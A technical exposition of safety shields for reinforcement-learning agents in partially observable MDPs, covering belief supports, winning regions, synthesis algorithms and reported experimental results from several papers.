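The tiger problem, a standard puzzle in this field, shows that evidence shrinks a support only when it rules out a state. An agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and may listen as often as it likes before opening one. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which listening gives a hint towards the correct side with probability 0.80, a hint towards the wrong side with probability 0.15, and an unmistakable signal with probability 0.05. Ten hints in a row that the tiger is on the left put the odds that it is there at about 19 million to one. Because hints can mislead, both states stay in the support, and a reach-avoid shield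 stops the agent from opening either door. An unmistakable signal reduces the support to one state, and the shield then lets the agent open the safe door. An agent that keeps listening will hear such a signal with probability one, after 20 attempts on average, so the initial support is winning.

Without the unmistakable signal, the support would not be winning, because the agent could make success as likely as it wished by listening longer, but never certain. This can happen with reach-avoid specifications but not with avoid specifications. For the latter, Belly and colleagues prove that if policies can bring the probability of failure arbitrarily close to zero, then some policy makes it exactly zero. From a belief whose support is not winning for an avoid specification, every policy therefore fails with at least some fixed positive probability, although that probability may be minute. Requiring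 certainty also has a computational advantage, because an algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches the goal with probability one, but no algorithm can decide in general whether policies can get arbitrarily close to probability one.

### Subsets and unions of winning supports

If a policy works from every state in a support, it also works from every state in any subset of that support, so every subset of a winning support is winning. Ruling out a state therefore never makes a safe situation unsafe. An agent whose support includes a few extra states is still safe, but more restricted.

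Unions are different. In this example, which ignores fuel for now, the rover starts at the foot of one of two hills, A and B, which look the same. It can wait or climb to the top. The hilltops also look the same, and it is too windy to stop there, so the rover must immediately go left or right. On hill A, left is a track back to the foot and right is a cliff. On hill B, it is the other way round.

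A rover can stay safe by going left if its only possible state is the top of hill A, and by going right if it is the top of hill B, so both single-state supports are winning. Their union is not winning, because going left is fatal on hill B, going right is fatal on hill A, and the rover gets no observation that distinguishes the two hills.

According to Junges and colleagues, the union of two supports is winning when the same policy wins from both. The rover's fuel satisfies this condition for the avoid specification because driving left towards the station is safe in every state of the safe set outside the station. Any set of safe fuel levels in one cell is therefore a winning support.

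The problem arises only when two supports merge into one set of possible states. The shield can safely store two winning supports as separate entries in its table, because the agent always knows which entry applies and can follow that entry's policy. A largest winning region therefore exists, and it is the collection of all winning supports.

### Why the shields for single states do not combine

Permitting only the actions that an ordinary observed-state shield allows in every possible state does not guarantee safety when the state is hidden. In the hills example, this method lets the rover climb. If the rover could see its state, climbing would be safe from the foot of either hill, because it would know which way to turn at the top. The observed-state shield therefore allows "climb" in both states. After the climb, the rover is on one of two identical hilltops, where the shield allows only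 left on A and only right on B. No action is allowed in both states, and whatever the rover does may be fatal.

| Possible states | Intersection of the single-state shields | Support shield |
|---|---|---|
| Foot of A | wait, climb | wait, climb |
| Foot of A, foot of B | wait, climb | wait |
| Top of A | left | left |
| Top of A, top of B | nothing | not a winning support |

Each single-state entry relies on the agent also knowing its state at the next step, but a rover that does not know which hill it is on will not know its next state either. The shield therefore has to block "climb" at the foot of the hill, while the rover can still wait.

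The intersection is still useful as a quick first test. By the subset property, any action that the support shield permits is safe in each possible state taken alone, so the single-state shields permit it too. Any action outside the intersection can therefore be ruled out without further work. For the avoid specification on the rover's track, the intersection even gives the right answer, since the rover can always drive home.

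### Permitting actions by where they lead

The correct rule looks at supports on both sides of the action. Let $N(B,a)$ be the set of all supports that the update can produce from $B$ after action $a$, one for each observation that might follow. With $W$ as the winning region, the shield permits

$$\nu(B) = \{\, a : N(B,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

The agent does not choose its observation, so every possible observation counts, including the least helpful one.

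For an avoid specification, the elimination procedure for observed states needs almost no change to find $W$. It now treats each support as a state, and a support counts as a failure if it contains any failure state. In the hills example, the first round removes the pair of hilltops because either direction may lead over a cliff. The pair of feet remains because the rover can wait there, but "climb" now leads to a removed support, so the shield blocks it.

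The calculation needs no special rule for observations. Suppose each hilltop had a coloured post, red on A and blue on B, and the camera always read the colour correctly. Climbing from the support that contains the feet of both hills would then lead to a support containing only the top of A or only the top of B. Both supports are winning, so the shield would permit the climb. Carr and colleagues give an example from the Evade environment, where an agent has to slip past a faster robot. At one point the shield blocks two of the agent's moves, and the agent instead scans the grid, which reveals the robot's position and shrinks the support.

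The table cannot use the current observation alone as its key. Junges and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze in which the agent sees only which directions are open. Three passages lead south from a corridor, one at each end and one in the middle. The goal is at the bottom of the middle passage, and the bottoms of the outer two are bad states. Halfway down, all three passages look the same. An agent that may be in either outer passage has to go north, where the walls show which end of the corridor it has reached. It can then walk to the middle and turn south. Halfway down the middle passage, it sees the same open directions as before but now has to continue south. The supports differ, so a support shield can permit "south" there and block it in the outer passages.

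For an avoid specification, every policy that obeys the shield is safe because the true state is always in the support, the support is always in $W$, and no support in $W$ contains a failure state. If $W$ contains every winning support, the shield is also as permissive as possible, for the same reason as when the state is observed.

Carr and colleagues warn that shields for avoid specifications may block every action and leave the agent stuck. Their definition allows this because it requires only that each permitted action lead to winning supports, which is trivially true of a shield that permits nothing. The remedy is to use a region that Junges and colleagues call deadlock-free, meaning that every support in it has at least one action that is certain to stay in the region. The elimination procedure guarantees this property, as it does for observed states. As long as the model is right,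 a shield never leaves the agent stuck if it permits every action that stays in a deadlock-free region.

The table can be very large because the number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states that look alike. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out this growth, and larger models need better algorithms than plain elimination. A better summary of the history would not always help, since policies for these specifications sometimes need memory exponential in the number of states, as Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) prove in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*.

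### Getting to the goal

A deadlock-free region keeps the rover safe, but the rover could stay at the foot of the hills forever and never reach its base camp. For reach-avoid specifications, Junges and colleagues also require the region to be productive, meaning that from every support in it, some sequence of permitted actions and possible observations leads to a support that contains only goal states.

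Checking this on the graph whose nodes are supports and whose arrows are updates can give the wrong answer, because the graph can contain a route that does not exist in the real process. Suppose the rover is waiting for a supply lander. The lander is either in orbit, with an even chance of landing each hour, or has crashed out of sight. Each hour the rover sees it land or sees nothing, and seeing nothing leaves both possibilities in the support. In the graph, the node "in orbit or crashed" therefore always has an arrow to "landed". Treating the graph as a random process gives the lander a new chance of landing every hour, so it arrives with probability one, even though a lander that has crashed will never arrive.

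Belly and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind, in which the graph of supports reaches its target with probability one but the POMDP does not. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, in which a system may settle unobserved into a state where it is safe forever, but is certain to fail eventually in the graph of supports. In both cases, the graph of supports does not capture that a hidden state persists from one step to the next.

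Junges and colleagues treat a win in the graph of supports as equivalent to a win in the POMDP. A belief that wins in the POMDP does have a support that wins in the graph, but the lander is a counterexample to the converse. Their main algorithm avoids the error because its constraints require a route to the goal from each possible state separately, which a productive region needs. The node "in orbit or crashed" does not meet this condition, since no route leads from "crashed" to "landed".

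Belly and colleagues also identify a large class of models in which any goal that looks achievable in the graph of supports is achievable in the model itself. In these models, the agent is certain to learn its exact state again and again, whatever it does. The rover on its track comes close to this, because it must return to the station within 12 moves to avoid exhausting its supply, and each arrival reveals its exact state.

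A productive region makes the goal reachable, and the policy still has to go there. Suppose the policy picks at random among the permitted actions and gives each at least some fixed probability. There are finitely many combinations of a true state and a support, and each has a route to the goal. Let $L$ be the length of the longest of these routes and $q$ the smallest probability of completing one. In every stretch of $L$ steps, the agent then has a chance of at least $q$ of arriving, so the probability that it is still travelling after $kL$ steps is at most

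$$(1-q)^k,$$

which tends to zero as $k$ grows.

The theorem of Junges and colleagues requires less than this, only a fair policy, which they define as one that takes every permitted action infinitely often in any support that keeps recurring. Read literally, the definition is slightly too weak. For example, the rover may be searching for a beacon that is in one of two craters. A search of the correct crater finds it half the time, and after every failed search the beacon moves to the other crater. A rover that alternates between left and right may search the wrong crater every time and never find the beacon. Its policy still counts as fair, because the support is "left or right" throughout and the rover takes both actions infinitely often. Always searching on the left would find the beacon with probability one, so the support is winning and the alternating policy is what fails. A rover that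 tosses a coin before each search finds the beacon with probability one quarter every time. Junges and colleagues have such randomising policies in mind, and the guarantee holds for these policies as long as no permitted action's probability approaches zero.

### What the model must contain

Carr and colleagues call the graph available to the designer a partial model. They define two ways in which its transition function $T'$ may relate to the true function $T$. The partial model overapproximates the real system if

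$$T(s,a,s') > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; T'(s,a,s') > 0,$$

so that it contains every real transition and perhaps some invented ones. It preserves the graph if the implication also holds in the other direction, so that the two have exactly the same transitions. For avoid specifications, overapproximation is enough. For reach-avoid specifications, their theorem requires the exact graph.

The sentence introducing the paper's theorem on avoid specifications reverses this condition, requiring each transition in the partial model to exist in the true POMDP. A model in which every move burns exactly 1 unit would meet the reversed condition, because such moves do occur, but a shield built from it could strand the rover. The theorem itself uses the formal definition above, which has the implication in the correct direction.

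With an overapproximating model, the list of possible states may include extra states, but it always contains the true state. If the true state is on the list before a move, the new true state is on the list afterwards, because the model includes the real transition. The shield has already checked that every support the model allows after the move is winning, including the one that arises. Extra transitions in the model can only add states to the list and make the shield block more actions.

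For a reach-avoid specification, an invented transition can also do harm. Suppose there is a pit between the two hills, and the model gives the rover a small chance of climbing out on each attempt. In the model, a rover that keeps trying gets out with probability one, so the shield lets it drive in. If the real slope is too steep to climb, the rover will stay in the pit forever, violating no avoid specification but never reaching the base camp. An invented transition that leads only to a failure state does no such harm and only restricts the rover's choices. The theorem requires an exact graph because a looser condition would have to distinguish harmful invented transitions from harmless ones.

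Carr and colleagues let the partial model differ from the real system only in its transitions and rewards, and assume that its observations are correct, but the same reasoning extends to observations. For an avoid specification, the model has to include every observation that each state can produce, and extra ones do no harm. For a reach-avoid specification, an invented observation, like an invented transition, can make the goal seem reachable when it isn't. If a designer wrongly believed that the tiger problem included an unmistakable signal of the tiger's location, the shield would let the agent into the room with the two doors, and the agent would listen there forever.

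Omitting a possible observation from the model is worse, as the example of the coloured posts shows. In the model, the top of hill A shows red and the top of hill B shows blue. Suppose the real camera misreads the blue post as red once in a thousand times, and the model omits this. The rover is at the foot of hill B but does not know which hill it is on. The shield permits the climb, as it should under this model. At the top, the camera reads "red". The first step of the update collects both hilltops, and the second discards the top of B because B cannot produce "red" in the model. The support now contains only the top of A, where the shield permits only "left". But the rover is on hill B, where "left" leads over the cliff and the shield has blocked the only safe action.

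The update builds each list of possible states from the previous one, so once the true state is gone, it can return only if a move from one of the wrong states happens to lead to it. Sometimes a later observation fits no state on the list, and the support becomes empty. This proves that the model is wrong, but on the hill the proof would come too late. The list of starting states needs the same care, because the true state can be left out there for the same reason and with the same effect.

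If the model had included the misreading, a "red" reading would have left both hilltops in the support, and the shield would have stopped the rover at the foot of the hill. The rover would be safe but would never climb, because of an error that occurs once in a thousand readings. The same trade-off arises when designers estimate a neural network's possible observations from data. In one of the four environments that Scarbro and Mangal tested, support shielding found no winning support.

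## Computing the winning region of larger models

The elimination procedure for hidden states treats each support as a state, so its cost depends on the number of supports. A group of $n$ states that produce the same observation has $2^n - 1$ nonempty subsets, each of which is a possible support. The rover can have 13 fuel levels in each of four cells, so its model has 52 states and $4 \times (2^{13}-1) = 32{,}764$ possible supports. With a 100-unit tank, it would have about $10^{31}$ possible supports.

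### Why no method is fast on every model

Deciding whether a support is winning is EXPTIME-complete. This means that a computer can solve the problem in at most $2^{p(n)}$ steps, where $n$ is the size of the input and $p$ is some polynomial, and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem solvable within such a bound. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. When the agent sees the state, the same question takes only polynomial time.

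Chatterjee and colleagues prove the hardness result for reaching a goal with probability one, and take the result for avoid specifications from earlier work on games. Their proof starts from a known way of turning hard computations into games in which the agent sees only part of the state and an opponent picks the outcome of each action. They replace the opponent with uniform random choices. If the opponent can defeat a policy, it can do so within a bounded number of steps, and random choices match the opponent's on those steps with positive probability. The agent can therefore succeed with probability one in the random version exactly when it can beat the opponent in the original game.

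An example in the same paper shows where the difficulty comes from. An agent enters one of $n$ loops without seeing which one. The loop lengths are the first $n$ primes, and all positions look the same. At each step the agent either moves one position along its loop or, with probability one half, returns to the start, which it can see. At the last position of loop $i$, action $i$ is fatal. An exit action is safe at the last position of any loop and fatal everywhere else.

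After some number of steps, the support contains one position from each loop. Action $i$ is safe if the position in loop $i$ is not the last one. When the step count is a multiple of all the primes, the support contains the last position of every loop, and only the exit action is safe. To know when this happens, the agent has to count to the product of the primes. With ten loops, the model has 131 states and this product is about 6.5 billion.

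Restricting the type of model does not necessarily make the problem easier. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) cites a proof that it remains EXPTIME-complete for models that reveal the agent's exact state from time to time, at least for a broad family of specifications that includes avoiding bad states and reaching a goal. But all these results concern the worst case, and many practical models are far easier to solve.

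### Listing the supports that can occur

The simplest method is to list only the supports that can arise from the starting one. A program applies the support update for every action and every possible observation, adds any new supports to the list, and repeats until it finds no more. It does not need to continue from a support that contains a failure state.

Without a gauge, the rover's support depends only on its cell and the number of moves since it last refuelled, because after $k$ moves it has between $12-2k$ and $12-k$ units left. Only eight of the 32,764 possible supports are reachable from a full tank and free of failure states. Elimination removes one of them, cell 3 with 2 to 7 units, and the other seven are winning.

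For a reach-avoid specification, the program needs to list pairs of a true state and a support. This prevents the error in the supply lander example, because a crashed lander stays crashed in the graph of pairs. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) proves that, once a model is in this expanded form, finding the winning states takes time linear in its size for avoid specifications and quadratic for reaching a goal. The exponential running time therefore comes entirely from the size of the expanded model.

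That size can still be too large. The example with ten loops has billions of reachable supports, and listing supports also failed on one of the benchmarks that Scarbro and Mangal used in 2026.

### Storing sets of supports as decision diagrams

A program can also handle many supports at once without listing them. It writes each support as a row of bits, one per state, with a 1 for each possible state. A decision diagram represents a set of these rows as a graph of yes-or-no tests on the bits, with identical parts merged. Sets with a regular structure can then take very little space. For example, the winning supports in cell 3 of the rover's track are the 127 that contain no fuel level below 6, and a diagram needs only six tests to describe them.

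Junges and colleagues built such a method on the model checker Storm, a program that automatically verifies properties of a model. They split each move into two steps to keep the description of the model small. The first step picks an action and an observation, and the second updates each bit separately.

The method has the advantage of looking for the largest winning region, but its diagrams can grow exponentially when the sets lack a regular structure. It also works on the graph of supports without the true states, so for a reach-avoid specification it can wrongly accept cases like the lander. This problem does not arise for avoid specifications.

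### Growing the region with a satisfiability solver

The main method of Junges and colleagues works in the opposite direction, starting with the goal states and adding supports for which it can find a simple winning policy. It finds these policies with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for variable values that satisfy a list of logical constraints, or reports that none exist.

The simplest policies to look for are memoryless, meaning that they choose an action from the current observation alone. Earlier work by Chatterjee, Chmelik and Davies showed how to write this search as constraints. A variable $A_{o,a}$ is true if the policy may take action $a$ after observation $o$, and a variable $C_s$ is true if the policy may bring the agent to state $s$. For each state $s$ with observation $o$, each action $a$ and each possible next state $s'$, the solver must respect

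$$C_s \wedge A_{o,a} \Rightarrow C_{s'},$$

and $C_s$ must be false for every bad state. To make sure that the agent can reach the goal, each state also gets a number $R_s$, its rank. From every state that the policy may visit, some action of the policy must have a possible outcome with a lower rank. Following these outcomes leads to the goal, since the ranks cannot fall forever in a finite model.

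Many winning supports have no memoryless winning policy, as the maze described earlier shows. Its corridor runs west to east through cells 1 to 5. Passages lead south from cells 1, 3 and 5 through the look-alike cells 6, 7 and 8 to cells 9, 10 and 11. Cell 10 is the goal, and cells 9 and 11 are bad.

An agent in cell 6 or 8 has to go north, but a memoryless policy that goes north there also goes north in cell 7, so it never reaches the goal. A policy that picks north or south at random may enter a bad cell. Therefore, no memoryless policy wins from {6, 8}.

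However, a memoryless policy does win from the corridor. It goes inwards from cells 1 and 5, chooses east or west at random in cells 2 and 4, which look alike, and goes south in cells 3 and 7. It would also go south in cells 6 and 8, but an agent that follows it from the corridor never enters them.

The algorithm stores the supports from which this policy wins and adds a shortcut, an artificial action that stands for "follow the stored policy from here on". In the model, the shortcut leads directly to the goal from any cell where the stored policy wins and to a bad state from any other cell. The solver can now find a memoryless policy for {6, 8}, which is to go north and then take the shortcut. The real agent goes north to the corridor, switches to the stored policy and later goes south through cell 7, and it needs to remember only that it has switched.

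The new policy also works from cell 7, because going north leads to cell 3, where the shortcut is available. The algorithm looks for such extensions before it moves on, so it can store the single support {6, 7, 8}, which covers seven supports by the subset property.

The full algorithm repeats this process until the solver finds no policy that wins from a new support. It uses extra variables to represent shortcuts instead of rebuilding the model in every round, and it keeps most of the constraints from one round to the next. A quick graph analysis handles easy cases first. For example, a state from which even an agent that could see the full state would risk failure can never be part of a winning support.

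### Why the result is safe but may be too small

The algorithm adds each support to the region together with a policy that wins from it, so the region is sound at every stage. A designer can stop the algorithm at any time and use the region found so far. Elimination lacks this property because some losing supports remain if it stops early.

The region may stop growing before it includes every winning support, because each new policy must be memoryless apart from its switch to a stored policy, and some winning supports need more memory than this. Consider a variant of the beacon search in which the rover knows that the beacon starts in the left crater, and searching the wrong crater is fatal. As before, the beacon changes craters after every failed search.

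The rover wins by alternating between left and right, but the algorithm does not find this policy. The two situations look the same, so a memoryless policy that searches on the left the first time may do so again the second time, which is fatal. A shortcut would help only if the algorithm had already found a winning policy for one of the two situations, but finding one for either depends on having one for the other. Adding one bit of memory to record whether the next search is odd or even solves the problem but doubles the number of states in the model. With enough added memory the algorithm finds every winning support, but the model then grows exponentially in the worst case.

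A region that is too small makes the shield more restrictive than necessary, but still safe. If the starting support is missing from the region, the designer has no shield, although one may still exist.

### What the 2021 tests measured

In measurements published in 2021, Junges and colleagues ran each method on one core of a laptop with 6 GB of memory and a limit of 15 minutes. The table gives times in seconds for six of their twelve instances. The iterative method is the one that uses the satisfiability solver. Its two columns give the time until the starting support was winning and the time until the algorithm found no more supports.

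| Instance | States | Supports | Iterative, start only | Iterative, full run | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, 4×4 grid | 331 | $3.5 \times 10^{5}$ | 17 | 19 | 400 |
| Rocks, 6×6 grid | 816 | $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 226 | 753 | over 900 |
| Refuel, 6×6 grid | 270 | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 2 | 6 | 219 |
| Avoid, 7×7 grid | 13,021 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | 40 | 745 | over 900 |
| Obstacle, 6×6 grid | 37 | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | under 1 | 2 | 6 |
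| Obstacle, 8×8 grid | 65 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | under 1 | 30 | out of memory |

In Rocks, the agent must bring back a valuable rock without collecting a dangerous one. In Avoid, it keeps its distance from patrols. In Obstacle, it crosses a grid with traps and sees only whether it is on a trap or at the exit. The iterative method completed all twelve instances, while the decision-diagram method completed only the three shown here.

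The number of states is a poor predictor of the number of supports. The larger Obstacle grid has 65 states and four observations, while Avoid has 13,021 states and 8,584 observations, yet both have about $2^{58}$ supports, as many as 58 states with the same observation would produce. The number of supports does not predict the running time either, since the iterative method took 30 seconds on one model and 745 seconds on the other.

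Stopping the computation as soon as the starting support is winning saves time but gives a much smaller region. On the larger Rocks grid, the region contained about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ supports at that point and $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ at the end. In experiments by Junges and colleagues, agents moving at random had visibly more freedom with shields from the larger regions.

They also tested the older method, which searches once for a policy with fixed memory and a fixed limit on the length of the route to the goal. With the best settings they found by hand, it was faster in some cases. On the larger Evade grid, it found a policy for the start in 270 seconds, while the iterative method took 576. But a designer does not know the best settings beforehand, and with one standard setting for all instances, the older method solved only four of the twelve.

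In their tests, the full run found the same regions as an exact computation. This is encouraging, but they could compare the two on only three instances, because the exact method did not finish the others within the limit.

### Dividing the model into parts

Splitting a large group of look-alike states can greatly reduce the number of supports. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* divides a model into parts, computes a shield for each and combines them. For the 8×8 Obstacle grid, the parts are the four quadrants. Each part also includes the states outside its quadrant that the agent can enter from it in one move. These states are final in the part's model, so an agent that reaches one stays there.

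While the agent is running, each part's shield tracks the possible states inside that part. If the agent may be in the top left or the top right quadrant, the support is split between the two quadrants' shields, and the agent may take only actions that both permit. The method assumes that every state belongs to at least one part and that each part accounts for every way the agent can start in it or enter it. The designer divides the model by hand. The paper suggests that software could look for weakly connected regions of the graph, but does not test this.

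The paper proves that, for an avoid specification, no sequence of permitted actions enters a bad state, but the theorem does not guarantee that a permitted action always exists. Suppose a designer splits the rover's track between cells 1 and 2, and the rover is in cell 1 with 3 units of fuel. The first part's shield permits "right" because the rover would reach cell 2 with 1 or 2 units left, which is not yet a failure. In cell 2, the second part's shield has to block both directions, since either move may use up the fuel. A shield for the whole track would require 6 units before permitting the move from cell 1.

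The same thing can happen when two parts each contain one of the look-alike hills from the earlier example. Both shields permit the climb, but at the top they permit no action in common. A designer using this method therefore needs to check that the combined shield never leaves the agent stuck. For reach-avoid specifications, the paper describes a procedure that sends the agent from part to part towards the goal, but proves no theorem about it.

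Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, handle borders more carefully. They begin with the part that contains the goal and compute its winning region. They then do the same for neighbouring parts, treating a border state as a goal only if it is winning in the part across the border. They repeat this until no region changes. The border condition rules out the rover's move with 3 units, because the state across the border is not winning.

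The combined region can miss winning supports. In an example from the paper, a robot stands just inside one room, next to the door to another, and has no safe way forward. It can go back through the door and try again until it slides one cell too far, as it sometimes does, and lands beyond the obstacle. In the whole model this succeeds with probability one. When the rooms are treated separately, each room's part can be counted as winning only if the other's already is, so neither is counted.

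Dividing the model makes it possible to compute shields for larger models. With a limit of 100,000 seconds, the compositional method completed several instances on which the undivided method ran out of time. It was also faster on a 10×10 Obstacle grid (55 seconds instead of 598) and an 8×8 Evade grid (213 seconds instead of 1,510), but slower on the smallest Obstacle grid (2 seconds instead of 1).

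The abstract claims that the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones. The state counts in the paper show a smaller gain. In Intercept, where the agent has to catch another robot before it leaves the grid, the largest instance the undivided method solved had 9,690 states, and the largest the compositional method solved had 49,235, about five times as many. The gain was a factor of about 1.6 in Obstacle and about 4 in Refuel. The paper gives no state count for the whole model of the largest Evade grid.

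The combined shields also caused no violations in the learning experiments. During training, agents with these shields reached the goal in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield for the whole model. After training, both groups reached the goal in 95% of runs.

Sheng and colleagues report a larger gain on a version of Rocks. With a one-hour limit, the undivided computation failed on a model with 37,000 states, while the divided one succeeded on a model with 1.2 million. The undivided computation also failed on a Refuel model with only 1,081 states, so the number of states is again a poor guide to how hard a model is.

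### Storing the region instead of the shield

A complete shield would be a table with one entry for every winning support, which is impossible to store when there are $10^{25}$ of them. Most entries would also never be used, because an agent only ever encounters a tiny fraction of the supports. Sheng and colleagues instead store only the winning region and compute the permitted actions when the agent needs them. For each action, the program checks whether every support that could follow is in the region.

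The subset property reduces the space needed to store the region. Junges and colleagues store only the largest winning supports for each observation, and a new support is in the region if it is a subset of one of them. On the rover's track, the avoid specification has 10,876 winning supports, but four entries are enough: any fuel level in cell 0, at least 2 units in cell 1, at least 4 in cell 2 and at least 6 in cell 3. If the rover is in cell 2 with 4 to 8 units, driving left leads to cell 1 with 2 to 7 units, which is a subset of the entry for cell 1, so the shield permits it. Driving right leads to cell 3 with 2 to 7 units, which is not a subset of the entry for cell 3, so the shield blocks it.

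Supports are stored as rows of bits, so each comparison is very fast. But the saving depends on the model. When many small supports are winning but their unions are not, as on the hilltops, the program has to store them separately, and their number can also grow exponentially.

### Choosing a method

Listing the reachable supports is worth trying first, even if the number of possible supports looks too large. If the listing finishes, elimination gives the largest winning region and proves that every other listed support is losing. Models in which the agent regularly learns its exact state, as the rover does at its station, are good candidates for this approach.

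If the list keeps growing, the iterative method is the natural next choice. It needs no settings for memory or route length. The designer can use the region as soon as it contains the starting support, and let the computation continue to make the shield less restrictive. If the computation ends and the region still lacks the starting support, adding one or two bits of memory to the model is worth trying before concluding that no shield exists. Decision diagrams are mainly useful when the designer needs the largest region for an avoid specification on a small model with a regular structure.

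Dividing the model is worthwhile when it is too large to solve whole and has natural boundaries, such as those between rooms with few doors. The version that checks border states against the neighbouring region is safer, especially if the agent cannot stop when it runs out of permitted actions.

A better sensor sometimes helps more than a better algorithm. The error-free float switch from the earlier example would split the rover's 13 fuel levels into groups of 5 and 8, reducing the number of possible supports in each cell from 8,191 to 286. The rover would also know more about how far it can safely go.

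## Running the shield with a learner or a planner

Once the winning region is in memory, the shield runs inside the loop in which the agent acts and observes. Every step goes through the same sequence:

1. The agent updates the belief support from its last action and the observation that followed.
2. The shield permits each action whose possible next supports all lie in the winning region.
3. The shield masks the remaining actions by setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the others.
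4. The agent picks a permitted action and carries it out.
5. The agent receives a new observation and, if it is learning, a reward.

For example, when the rover without a gauge returns from cell 3 to cell 2 with 4 to 8 units remaining, the shield permits only "left". If the rover's neural network gives "right" a probability of 0.8 and "left" 0.2, the mask changes these to 0 and 1.

The mask has to cover a learner's random exploratory actions as well as the ones its network prefers. The support update has to use the action the agent carried out. If a post-shield replaced "right" with "left" but the update still used "right", the support would place the rover in the wrong cell.

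### The support as an input and the mask as a limit

A designer can also give the support to the learner as an extra input to its network. Carr and colleagues call the component that supplies the support a state estimator, and they test it with and without the mask. The estimator needs only the graph and the history. The mask also needs a winning region, which the designer would not have to compute if the estimator alone were enough.

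Adding the support to the learner's input helps because the learner no longer has to remember earlier observations. Suppose an agent sees an orange or a blue light at the start of an episode, and the right action at the end depends on the colour. Without an estimator, the learner has to discover that the light matters and remember its colour until the end. The estimator's support contains only states that are possible given that colour, so the learner can choose the final action from its current input.

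However, the support shows which states the agent may be in, but not what its actions will do. Carr and colleagues give the example of switching on a light, which is safe unless there is a gas leak. A learner whose input distinguishes a leak from no leak will learn more quickly to avoid the switch when there is one, but it still has to learn this from experience.

Even a learner with this experience may accept a risk that a shield would block. In one Obstacle episode in Carr and colleagues' appendix, a deep Q-network estimated the total reward after moving south at 784 and after moving west at 733. South was a good move from some of the possible states but dangerous from others. When the support contained only the dangerous states, the estimate for south was −456. The network's estimates therefore reflected the danger, but the likely gain outweighed it. The agent went south twice and hit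 a trap, which carried a penalty of 1,000.

Carr and colleagues also tested an unshielded learner whose inputs were the observation, the support and the list of actions that the shield would permit. In Obstacle, it still did far worse than a shielded learner that received only the observation, so having the list as an input did not make up for the lack of a shield.

The mask can also speed up learning. Suppose the first move leads to one of three regions: a harmless dead end, a region from which the agent always reaches the goal, and a region with a shorter route to the goal but a small risk of disaster. A learner that starts with random moves at first enters the second region in only a third of its episodes, and it may prefer the risky region for a long time. A reach-avoid shield allows the agent to enter only the second region, starting with the first episode.

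### What the 2023 experiments measured

Carr and colleagues tested shields in six grid environments: Rocks, Refuel, Evade, Avoid, Intercept and Obstacle. Computing the shields took between 2 and 167 seconds. They tested the shields with five learning algorithms: deep Q-learning, its variant double deep Q-learning, proximal policy optimization, soft actor-critic and REINFORCE. The main results are for REINFORCE, which plays whole episodes and then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. It trained for 5,000 episodes, while the others trained for 100,000 steps.

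| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The counts are averages over the six environments. With at most one violation per episode, the unshielded learner failed in 63% of its 5,000 training episodes. The caption mentions 5,000 episodes for the table as a whole and gives no separate total for the counts after training, so it is unclear whether they also cover 5,000 episodes. If they do, the trained agent without a shield still failed in about 20% of episodes. These counts cannot come from the regular evaluations during training, because 10 episodes after every 100 training episodes add up to only about 500 per run. The rows are still comparable if each used the same number of episodes.

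Obstacle shows how a shield can help a learner find rewards. Without a shield, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps on average. With one, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps on average. REINFORCE therefore had successful episodes early and learned much faster than it did without the shield. Shielded learners also learned quickly when given the support as an input, but needed roughly 2,000 episodes without it.

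In Evade, by contrast, the shield barely improved the learner's reward, partly because successes remained rare. A random policy reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and only 8% with one. Carr and colleagues also explain that the shield often blocked nothing, and that when it did block a move, the agent could usually choose an equally good one or scan the grid. The blocked moves carried only a very small risk of collision, so preventing them hardly changed the average reward, which makes it a poor measure of what the shield achieved here.

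A shield can lower the reward in short episodes. In Refuel, the rover needs some luck with its moves to reach the goal on the fuel it has. The shield sends it back to recharge before it goes too far from a station, so it may need several attempts. An unshielded rover risked running out of fuel and often arrived in under 13 steps, so it earned more than the shielded rover in very short episodes. This advantage disappeared as the episodes grew longer.

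Other tests suggest that the hidden state was the main difficulty. When the agent could see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in every environment, even without a shield. Extra rewards for approaching the goal sped up early learning, but they could reduce final performance and seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks. The shield raised the average reward in all of these variants, but both versions of deep Q-learning struggled to find the best policy even with a shield.

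### Switching the shield off

A designer may want to remove the shield after training because it is too restrictive, or because a policy is easier to verify formally without one. Carr and colleagues trained agents behind a full shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

The sudden switch led to an average of 1,867 violations during training. If the shield was on for the first 1,000 episodes of those runs, the agent failed in 47% of the remaining 4,000. In the rover example, this can happen because the shield permits driving right in cell 2 on the way out, so the rover learns that this move leads to rock samples. On the way home the shield always blocks the same move, so the rover never experiences its consequences. Without the shield, its network may output "right" in both situations.

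When the shield fades out, it still stops most of the actions it would otherwise block, but it occasionally lets one through, and the learner receives any penalty that follows. This reduced violations to 27 during training and 5 afterwards, compared with 1,023 afterwards for the agent that never had a shield. According to the abstract, agents "remain safe" after shielded training, but according to the paper's discussion, fading does not prevent every violation.

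Fading the shield gives up the guarantee. The zeros for the permanent shield follow from a proof that holds for every policy if the model is right. The 5 is a measurement of one algorithm in six small environments, and nothing ensures that the next policy will do as well. The learner also becomes cautious by committing violations during training, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not with a rover that nobody can recover. It learns little about dangers that are too rare to occur while the shield fades. If a mistake strands the rover once in 10,000 attempts, the rover will probably make that mistake throughout training without being stranded. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield where some bad outcomes are unfortunate but not critical to safety.

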